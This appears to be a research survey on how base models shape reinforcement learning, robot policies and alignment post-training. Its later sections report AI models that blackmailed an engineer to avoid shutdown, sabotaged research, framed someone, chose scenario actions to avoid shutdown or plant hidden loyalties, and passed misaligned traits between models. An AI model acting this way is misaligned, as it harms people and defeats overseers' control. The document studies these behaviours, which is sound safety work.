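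On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both of these harder ranges, by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or far too hard.

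Another experiment moved the same arithmetic into a new kind of story. Pretraining included only the simplest problems set in these stories, with two operations each. When they made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the new stories. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The base model needed some experience of the basic steps in the new setting, but not examples of the hard problems.

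### What the base model holds for the task

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these studies disagree because their models started in different states. Qu proposes two measures. *Full-solution support* is how often the model produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts. *Primitive coverage* is how reliably the model can carry out each step when told which step to take.

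If a pretrained model can already perform the individual steps of a task and often produces whole solutions, Qu expects reinforcement learning mainly to make success more reliable. If the model can perform the steps but rarely produces a whole solution, it has to learn to combine them, and reinforcement learning can teach this only if some attempts succeed. If the model can't perform the steps either, it needs more training data first.

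Qu tested this on three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. Each problem gave a five-digit string and a sequence of two to four operations to apply to it. There were two kinds of operation. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, applying the first to 48213 gives 82134, and applying the second to that gives 12134.

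Qu prepared versions of each model with different training, then gave all of them the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@1 percentages before and after those updates.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
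| Moving, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17 | 0.1 → 23 | 0.5 → 40 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 combined examples | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| Both, then 300 combined examples | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

All nine versions that solved any test problem before reinforcement learning improved. Of the nine that solved none in 64 attempts per problem, eight stayed at zero. Full-solution support, meaning that a version could already solve whole problems, therefore correctly predicted whether reinforcement learning would help in 17 of 18 cases. Primitive coverage, meaning that it could perform each operation separately, did so in only 13. Two versions performed both operations almost perfectly but learned nothing, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. Three others improved although they nearly always failed the addition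 step when Qu tested it alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that considering primitive coverage improves a prediction based on full-solution support.

Half of the proposal therefore has good evidence, at least on a toy task, and fits the earlier studies reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues saw only sharpening where the base model already solved nearly everything within 128 attempts, and wider gains where it succeeded only occasionally. Bansal and colleagues found that a base model's pass@k was a good predictor of its pass@k after reinforcement learning. The fit is looser for Composer 2 and *KARL*, since neither report samples the base model often enough to distinguish missing solutions from rare ones.

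Qu suggests another way to look for hidden ability: give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it can finish. A model that finishes easily but never solves the problem alone probably has trouble combining steps, rather than carrying them out. Jump-Start RL uses the same idea of supplying the first steps, but for training.

The exception in the table, Gemma with both operations learned separately, shows how easily a test can miss such an ability. It failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems before reinforcement learning. Qu later checked the 2,000 training problems and found that Gemma had solved six of them at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were enough for reinforcement learning to raise Gemma's success rate on the test problems to 48%.

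## Robot policies built on vision-language models

Qu's puzzles were new to the base models, but they were text, and those models had already trained on enormous amounts of text. Robots are a harder test of transfer. A vision-language model trains on images and text from the web, so it can describe a mug on a table, but it hasn't learned to control an arm to pick one up. Vision-language-action models start from such networks and usually learn motor commands by imitating recorded demonstrations.

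### Copied weights and new parts

A vision-language model contains a vision encoder and a language model, which processes the encoder's features together with the words of an instruction. The robot policy starts with copies of both, which researchers call the backbone. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), the early system RT-2 started from PaLI-X (55 billion weights) and OpenVLA from Prismatic (7 billion). A later policy, π0, started from PaliGemma (3 billion).

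The developer then needs a way for the language model to produce movements. RT-2 and OpenVLA divide the range of each movement into small intervals and give each interval a token, so the model predicts an action the same way it predicts text.

Alternatively, a small new network, called an action head, converts the backbone's features into numbers that specify the movement. One policy in *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a head with 6.6 million weights and a backbone with 3.8 billion.

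π0 uses a larger action network, trained by *flow matching*. During training, the software blends a demonstrated action $a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$a_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau a, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

and the network learns to predict the direction $a - \varepsilon$ from the blend and the backbone's features. To choose an action, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. If the noise is −0.2 and the right action is 0.8, the direction is 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 lead from one to the other. Different noise can lead to different actions, so the network can represent several good ways of doing a task.

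*StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attached four such designs to the same backbone, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated household tasks for a humanoid robot, action tokens reached 45.0% success, the two flow-matching designs 48.9% and 52.8%, and the simple head 53.8%. Tokens were also worse on nearly all the other benchmarks, while the remaining three designs usually performed about equally well.

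The action head starts from random weights, so only part of the policy is pretrained. Robot training then usually updates every weight. Ye and colleagues set the learning rate for the pretrained weights to a tenth of the rate for the new ones.

### Pretrained and random backbones

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, trained the same policy starting from Qwen3-VL's weights and from random weights. Besides RoboCasa, they used LIBERO-10, which has long tabletop tasks for one arm, and SimplerBridge, which uses simulation to test policies trained on recordings of a real arm. The table shows success rates as percentages.

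| Benchmark | Simple head, random start | Simple head, pretrained | Flow matching, random start | Flow matching, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 66.6 | 92.4 | 68.6 | 91.8 |
| SimplerBridge | 19.4 | 45.8 | 28.9 | 50.5 |
| RoboCasa | 20.3 | 49.5 | 30.1 | 51.7 |

Training from scratch lowered performance by 22 to 29 percentage points in every comparison. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap on Calvin, a benchmark where the robot attempts five tasks in a row in a scene with unfamiliar colours. A policy built on Qwen2.5-VL completed an average of 3.9 tasks when training started from pretrained weights and 1.4 when it started from random ones.

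Both studies trained the two versions on the same schedule, so they don't show whether the randomly initialized version would catch up with longer training. The robot datasets are also small for networks of this size, and the effective data transferred from pretraining is largest relative to the real data when task data is scarce.

Much of the benefit may come from pretrained vision rather than from language. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a policy with 49 million weights and no vision-language model. Its vision encoder started from DINOv2, which was trained on images without text, and a tiny language encoder processed the instructions. The policy succeeded in 97.0% of attempts on the full LIBERO benchmark, about as often as policies with billions of weights. Starting the vision encoder from random weights lowered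 this to 78.1%. But LIBERO tests the policy only on tasks it was trained on, so these results can't show whether knowledge from the web would help with an unfamiliar object or request.

### Choosing a base model

Ye and colleagues also trained one policy on several benchmarks at once and varied only the backbone. The table gives success rates in percent. WidowX is the arm in SimplerBridge, and the RoboTwin tasks require two arms.

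| Starting weights | LIBERO | WidowX | RoboTwin | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5 | 24.8 | 65.6 | 28.8 |
| Florence-2 | 93.2 | 53.4 | 77.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 95.5 | 65.6 | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 97.8 | 70.2 | 88.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.2 | 71.3 | 88.3 | 56.1 |

Stronger backbones generally gave better policies, but the differences among the Qwen models were small. The paper also reports another WidowX score, 65.2, for what appears to be the same Qwen3-VL policy, so a gap of five points may not be meaningful. Florence-2 has fewer than a billion weights, which may partly explain its lower scores. Reducing Qwen3-VL from 4 to 2 billion weights lowered its WidowX score by 18 points, while increasing it to 8 billion raised the score by only about one.

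Zhang and colleagues tested whether vision-language models that score higher on general tests, mostly questions about images, produce better robot policies. They built policies on nine models and compared the policies' results with the models' test scores. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerBridge and −0.19 on LIBERO-10. The policy built on Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine models, was the worst on Calvin and the best on SimplerBridge.

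The negative correlations are weak evidence. With nine models, a correlation needs to be larger than about 0.67 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. All nine SimplerBridge scores lie between 44.8% and 60.4%. Each comes from 96 attempts, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points. The general scores are rough too, because the researchers had fewer test results for the models outside the Qwen family and adjusted those models' scores downwards.

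The training set-up may matter more than the choice of backbone. Zhang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both put a simple head on the 4-billion-weight Qwen3-VL and gave it one camera image, yet the first team's policy reached 44.4% on LIBERO-10 and the second's reached 92.4%. The nine backbones differed far less, ranging from 43.0% to 55.8%. A better backbone's advantage could easily go undetected when the training recipe leaves half the tasks unsolved. In these studies, a pretrained start was much better than a random one, but a developer choosing between two good models would learn more from a short robot test than from their general scores.

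### Why the backbone still needs training

The pretrained features are a good starting point for learning control, but they are not sufficient. When Lin and colleagues froze the whole backbone and trained only the simple head, the success rate was 1% or lower on all three benchmarks. A flow-matching network trained on the same frozen features reached 44% on LIBERO-10, less than half its score with a trainable backbone.

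Most of the change needed to turn a vision-language model into a robot policy seems to be in the vision encoder. Zhang and colleagues found that freezing the encoder lowered PaliGemma's Calvin score from 3.5 tasks to 0.5, while freezing the word embeddings made almost no difference. They then trained Qwen3-VL to predict action tokens from real images of a robot working, before building a policy with the encoder frozen. Success on SimplerBridge rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the first stage updated the encoder, but only to 28.0% when it updated just the language model.

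Zhang and colleagues conclude that answering questions about images and controlling a robot arm require different visual features. However, the first training stage also exposed the encoder to the kind of scene the robot works in. Training it on the same images without the actions would show how much that exposure contributes.

Developers often prepare a backbone by training it to answer questions about robot scenes. Zhang and colleagues found that this slightly lowered Calvin scores for every dataset they tried, including one that improved the model's answers on the dataset's own test by 60%. Lin and colleagues saw gains of up to 4 points on LIBERO-10 and losses of up to 8 on SimplerBridge. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) found that training on such questions helped on a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

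Training on extra robot data can also raise or lower a policy's success rate. Ye and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL on about 230,000 recordings from many different robots, which lowered its later success rate on RoboCasa from 53.8% to 27.8%. Lin and colleagues used recordings from AgiBot robots instead and raised the success rate on the same benchmark from 49.5% to 52.0%. The AgiBot recordings show two-armed work similar to the RoboCasa tasks, which probably explains much of the difference.

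### What robot training erases

Training every weight on robot data can destroy abilities the backbone had. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image. Its score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have recognised the objects. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a related case in which a policy could no longer describe the scene it was manipulating, which ChatVLA's developers called "spurious forgetting".

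In *TwinBrainVLA*, mixing ordinary questions about images into the robot data did not prevent the loss, even with equal amounts of each. A method called Knowledge Insulation also mixes the data, but it lets the action network read the backbone's features without passing gradients back into the backbone. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports that the method made training faster and improved generalisation, whereas letting the gradients through damaged the backbone.

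Another approach is to update few weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction made from two thin matrices,

$$W = W_0 + \lambda\,\tfrac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and $\lambda$ is normally 1. For a matrix with 2,560 rows and columns and $r = 16$, the correction has about 82,000 weights instead of 6.6 million.

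Lin and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning when they trained Qwen3-VL to locate objects in images, before any robot training. Their LoRA version also updated the last quarter of the vision encoder's layers. MMBench is a general test of image understanding. The last column shows the average of later success on LIBERO-10 and RoboCasa.

| Training on object locations | Score on that task, out of 10 | MMBench | Later robot success |
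|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.2 | 71.4 |
| LoRA | 5.6 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| All weights | 6.8 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

Full fine-tuning taught the new task better but produced a worse robot policy. Increasing $\lambda$, which sets the size of the correction, from 0 to 1 raised success on LIBERO-10 from 92.4% to 95.6%, but doubling it to 2 lowered success to 92.7%. Both methods used the same learning rate, so a lower rate might have reduced the damage from full fine-tuning. The MMBench scores were also measured before robot training, so they don't show which abilities the finished policies retained. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites more direct evidence from Hancock and colleagues, who used LoRA for the robot training itself and largely preserved the backbone's abilities.

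A developer can also try to repair the loss afterwards. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merges the weights of a finished policy with those of a vision-language model, without further training.

A robot policy can also forget earlier robot tasks as it learns new ones, but studies disagree on how much. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports little forgetting, while *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when policies learned from one set of real-world demonstrations after another.

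### Learning to act without images

Robot training can also teach a policy to ignore its instructions. Each demonstration pairs hundreds of images with a single instruction, so the policy can often infer the right movement from the images alone. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training a policy on short movements such as "move upward to approach the target". The policy moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases with the usual image, but in 35% when that image was replaced with one from the opposite movement.

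They then cut 9,560 demonstrations into 33,116 short segments, described each movement in words and removed the images. They pretrained one policy on this data to predict movements from the description and the robot's own position. For comparison, they pretrained another policy on the same segments with their images. They then trained all the policies on the test tasks with images. The table shows success rates as percentages. MetaWorld is another set of simulated tasks for one arm.

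| Robot pretraining | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 92.9 | 38.3 |
| With images | 79.8 | 94.4 | 48.3 |
| Without images | 83.0 | 95.3 | 81.7 |
| Both, mixed | 87.5 | 95.8 | 83.3 |

Pretraining without images worked better than pretraining with them, most clearly on the real arm. Each policy made 60 attempts there, so the difference between the last two rows is a single attempt. These tasks suited the method because the starting scene was the same for every target and only the instruction specified the goal, such as which of four buttons to press. Chen and colleagues found that instructions matter mainly in such cases. Removing them lowered success from 95.8% to 9.2% on LIBERO tasks where the scene didn't reveal the goal, but slightly raised it on RoboTwin, where the goal was clear from the scene.

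The results cast doubt on the assumption that robot pretraining should always include images, but not on the value of starting from a vision-language model. Even the policy with no robot pretraining started from one, InternVL3-1B.

### General models as robot controllers

Some general-purpose models can command robots directly. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), one of these models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 28.97 out of 100 on the simulated RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of all 40 public robot policies. The best of those policies, DM0.5, scored 24.90. Astra scored about twice as high as DM0.5 on tests of generalisation but about half as high on precise tasks (12.65 against 24.82).

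*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) argues that pretrained models already have many of the abilities needed for manipulation but lack a suitable way to express actions. The RoboDojo results partly support this. Dong and colleagues report that Astra scored 51.90 with a different set of motion and perception tools, although those tools also performed part of the task.

Speed is a serious obstacle. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), a 30-second simulation of a moving humanoid robot needed 250 calls to GPT-6 Astra, averaging 40 seconds each. The simulation paused during every call, so the run took almost three hours. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts when it issued every command itself, and in 24 when π0.5, a successor to π0, carried out the movements and Astra corrected its targets.

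## Behaviour inherited from pretraining, and how far later training changes it

Robot training lowered Qwen3-VL's score on simple questions about images almost to zero, so later training can destroy a base model's abilities. It is less clear whether later training also removes a base model's tendencies, such as how it acts when it could gain by deceiving its user. Developers who copy weights usually assume that these tendencies are harmless or easy to train away.

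### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A thermostat switches the heating on at 18°C because somebody wrote that rule into it. The developers of a trained network instead choose the data, the loss and the training procedure, and the network's behaviour follows from those choices, often in ways they did not foresee. Such behaviour is not designed directly, in the sense that no line of code specifies it, though the developers may welcome it.

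In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) study behaviour that comes from patterns in training data that neither people nor leading language models can reliably spot beforehand. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on harmless instructions and answers that never mentioned safety, and the model's rate of unsafe answers to attack prompts rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. Training on secure code raised the rate to 47.85%, while training on insecure code raised it to 45.40%. Differences this small may partly be noise, but the order is not what one would expect from the content of the data.

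Like behaviour inherited from pretraining, behaviour learned from a reward is not written down explicitly. When Cursor trained Composer 2 with a reward for good coding work, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, which nobody had asked for. A developer who finds an odd habit in a finished agent therefore can't tell from the habit alone whether it came from the base model or from later training.

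### Same later training, different starts

Suppose an agent sometimes lies about tasks it failed to complete. To test whether the starting weights are responsible, an experimenter can take two base models that differ in one respect, such as whether their pretraining data included certain documents. The experimenter gives both models identical later training, then counts how often each one lies. If the rates differ by more than they do between repeated runs of the same model, the difference comes from the starting weights.

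Let $b(s,t)$ be how often a model with starting weights $s$ and later training $t$ shows the behaviour, with $t=0$ for no later training. The share of the original difference that survives is

$$\frac{b(s_1,t)-b(s_2,t)}{b(s_1,0)-b(s_2,0)}.$$

A value near 1 means later training left the difference intact, and a value near 0 means it erased the difference. A negative value means later training reversed the order of the two models.

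Comparing a finished model with its own base model takes fewer resources but gives less evidence about where a behaviour came from. If both behave the same way, the finished model may have inherited the behaviour or learned it again during later training.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the full test on language models with 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, which took about 20,000 chip-hours. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One trained on ordinary data. For another, a blocklist removed most text about AI, which was about 9% of the web text. The other two trained on ordinary data plus invented articles, stories and research papers, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems facing a temptation and behaving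 badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue its own goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining power. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, as a percentage.

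| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Every scenario appeared with its two actions in both orders, so a model that ignored the content would score 50%. The ordinary model's 45% is therefore a weak preference for the aligned action, and 51% is almost no preference. Removing text about AI lowered the rate, so that text has some influence. The clearest result is the 9% rate, which also carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover.

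All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of answers in which one answer was marked as better. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model that had read about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. The gap between them was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 afterwards, so about 70% of it remained, though that figure is approximate because the prompts before and after post-training were different.

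The researchers trained each version only once, but a gap of 25 points is probably too large to be due to chance. It is less clear how far this result applies to post-training in general. Most of the safety examples concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the scenarios tested deception and power-seeking by the AI. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have closed more of the gap. The researchers also did not train the models with reinforcement learning. Finally, choosing between two written actions is much simpler than working as an agent.

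### When bad examples did no lasting harm

After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, both with and without the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. It still did worse than the model that had read about well-behaved AI. This suggests that models don't simply copy the behaviour they read about, because the model that read about misaligned AI would then have been the worst of the three.

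Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, the starting weights would affect how well later training works, in addition to passing on tendencies. Chance is another possible explanation, since the two base models started only six points apart.

When the researchers added documents about misaligned AI only near the end of base training, the models remained more misaligned after post-training. Documents about well-behaved AI also worked when added late. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of base training scored two points worse than one trained on them throughout, with about a tenth as many documents. A developer could therefore use this method on a downloaded base model without repeating its pretraining, though it lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 points.

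The benefit was fairly narrow. The documents hardly changed the models' answers on a general personality test. They also did not protect the models from a known problem in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.

### The case that post-training is shallow

Researchers who call post-training shallow may mean that its effects disappear with further training, or that they don't extend to situations unlike the training examples. A training method can have one of these weaknesses without the other.

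*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) offers a theory of why the effects disappear. It treats a language model as a compressed record of its training data, far more of which comes from pretraining than from alignment. The models of Tice and colleagues, for example, were trained on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in its first stage, a ratio of almost 140 to 1. Ji and colleagues argue that a model is therefore hard to move away from its pretrained behaviour and returns to it easily.

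One study tested for resistance by comparing training towards aligned answers with training in the opposite direction. It used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, and three datasets covering instructions, truthfulness and safety. The training loss was lower in the opposite direction for every model and dataset. The models therefore fitted those answers more easily, but this may be because some text is easier to predict, and training loss does not measure behaviour.

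*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises evidence that fine-tuning can return models towards their pretrained behaviour. Models trained on more aligned examples behaved better at first but got worse faster when they were later fine-tuned on bad ones. The extra alignment training would do harm only if these models eventually behaved worse than those trained on fewer aligned examples, and a faster decline doesn't imply that. Suppose each step of bad fine-tuning removes a tenth of a model's distance from its pretrained behaviour. A model 10 points above that behaviour loses 1 point in the first step, and a model 5 points above it loses half a point. The first model falls twice as fast but stays ahead at every step.

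The same paper finds that the training examples that contribute most to the return are those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have said. A developer may therefore be able to preserve more of the alignment by choosing fine-tuning data carefully.

Even harmless training can weaken alignment. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 invented documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a set of questions about animal welfare, while a version trained on compassionate answers to questions scored 40%. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so the gap in scores is weak evidence of which format works better. Its disappearance contrasts with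 the lasting effect in *Alignment Pretraining*, where even the late additions came to 500 million tokens, about 100 times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, looked for inheritance inside the network by comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model made by training Llama 3.1 8B further on cybersecurity text and then on instructions. Both models judged whether scripts in PowerShell, a command language for Windows, were malicious. Each of the 293 pairs of scripts had one malicious and one harmless script with similar suspicious commands, so the commands alone were not enough to tell them apart.

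The experiment concerned attention heads, the parts of a layer that collect information from earlier in the text. Fetterman replaced the output of selected heads with their output on the other script in the pair, then measured how far the model still favoured the answer "malicious". Replacing the output of four heads in one layer reduced the average margin from 4.71 to 0.89, a fall of 81%. A route through one early head and three of those four accounted for 77%. Either change reversed the model's answer in 87 of the 293 pairs. Switching heads off had a smaller effect, which suggests that other parts of the network also contribute.

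Llama used the same route, so the security training had adapted an existing detector rather than building a new one. It had concentrated the decision in the existing heads and tied them more closely to particular commands. Both models descend from Llama 3.1 8B and probably inherited the route from it, but this is evidence from one task and one pair of models. Behaviour can also change when the mechanism is inherited, as Foundation-Sec was better than Llama at classifying scripts in their usual form.

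### Training on reasons

The strongest evidence that the effects of later training can carry over to new situations comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or training on other tasks might have encouraged it. Or safety training might have covered ordinary conversations but not agents with tools, so that in the tests the models fell back on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

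They concluded that the third explanation was largely right. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if safety training had shaped only the Claude character. In a version of the inheritance test, they also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AI, then gave it the same general conversation training as a model not trained on the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

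A larger set of documents, which combined stories with texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), worked better and lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Tice and colleagues had found that fiction helped much less than documents about specific high-stakes situations. They suggest that their models may have been too small to apply lessons from everyday stories to such situations. Anthropic's stories also described the characters' reasons and inner thoughts, which may have helped.

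Kutasov and colleagues then compared several kinds of example conversation. The table shows the average rate of misaligned actions in three tests, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
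| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training Claude on thousands of examples of the right action had only a modest effect, even though the situations closely resembled the tests. Examples that also explained the choice worked much better. The examples least like the tests were conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, with no tools to use. Training on these conversations matched the best result with 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also did best in a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on situations like those in the tests had not improved the audit results.

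The reasons are a likely cause of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. To produce the advice set, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, so most of the benefit depended on it. The rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways.

The effect also lasted through some further training. The researchers applied the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents, and those three kept their advantage. However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Ji and colleagues were concerned with later training that works against the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat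 if its reward encouraged cheating.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence that post-training can have broad effects. In the study, AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents could train the target model for about 30 minutes at a time on one chip. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten problems and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests did not cover whether the improvements survive later training for another purpose.

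Anthropic's interpretability team is more cautious. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods had not prevented such behaviour.

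The two Anthropic publications are compatible. The fall from 22% to 15% is an example of poor generalisation, and Kutasov and colleagues found a better method only by trying many datasets against tests they had kept out of training. Some later training clearly carries over to new situations, but a developer can't assume that training on a particular dataset will carry over without testing it.

### Filtering what the model learns from

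A developer who controls pretraining can try to keep unwanted behaviour out of the base model by removing data that might teach it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, this helped much less than adding good examples, perhaps because the filtered model had little information about how an AI should act when the stakes are high.

Filtering can also fail because a model may work out what the filter removed. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in small models trained on facts about imaginary drugs. A statement that drug B leads to heart failure counted as safe, because a patient might ask about side effects, while naming drug B as a way to cause heart failure counted as harmful. The researchers removed every harmful statement from pretraining and trained the model to refuse harmful questions. When an attacker supplied the first word or so of an answer, the model still gave harmful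 information in 31% of cases. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the figure was 43%. The model had learned the same facts, in the opposite direction, from the safe statements.

Removing every mention of dangerous side effects brought both figures close to zero but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. The researchers got better results by removing only the harmful statements and adding a short label after each passage to mark it as safe or unsafe. The model learned to produce these labels as it wrote and to stop after an unsafe passage. The attacks then succeeded 8% and 2% of the time, and accuracy on safe questions was 75%. Labels also made a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on real web text more resistant to attack.

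Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal took away 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

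Moonshot probably did not filter the pretraining data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) also concludes that the two models share a base and differ mainly in post-training. The removal therefore shows what happens when a developer filters later training but leaves the base model unchanged. Most of the new hacking skill remained, perhaps because reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks teaches many of the same abilities.

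Developers who download the weights of K3.1 Pro and build on them inherit whatever hacking ability it still has. The test score does not measure how much fine-tuning on attack examples would restore the missing 9.5 points.

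## Traits passed between models that share starting weights

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's written answers, even when the answers have nothing to do with that trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. A developer who tries to avoid inheriting a model's behaviour by training on its answers instead of copying its weights may therefore inherit some of it anyway, even after reading every answer.

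### From number lists to a favourite animal

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the best-known experiment, which has four steps:

1. A teacher model receives a hidden instruction, such as to love cats and think about them all the time. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
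3. A student with the same starting weights trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

In one version, the hidden instruction was to love wolves. The students were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, trained and tested with that model's usual system prompt (the text placed before every conversation). The most affected of these students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers, up from 8.9% before training.

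Training on any number lists might change a model's answers, so a fair control is a second student trained on lists from a teacher without the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many such controls for Pythia-160M, a small language model. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did. Among those students, the median rise over the matched control was 35 percentage points. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, note that Cloud and colleagues passed on misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

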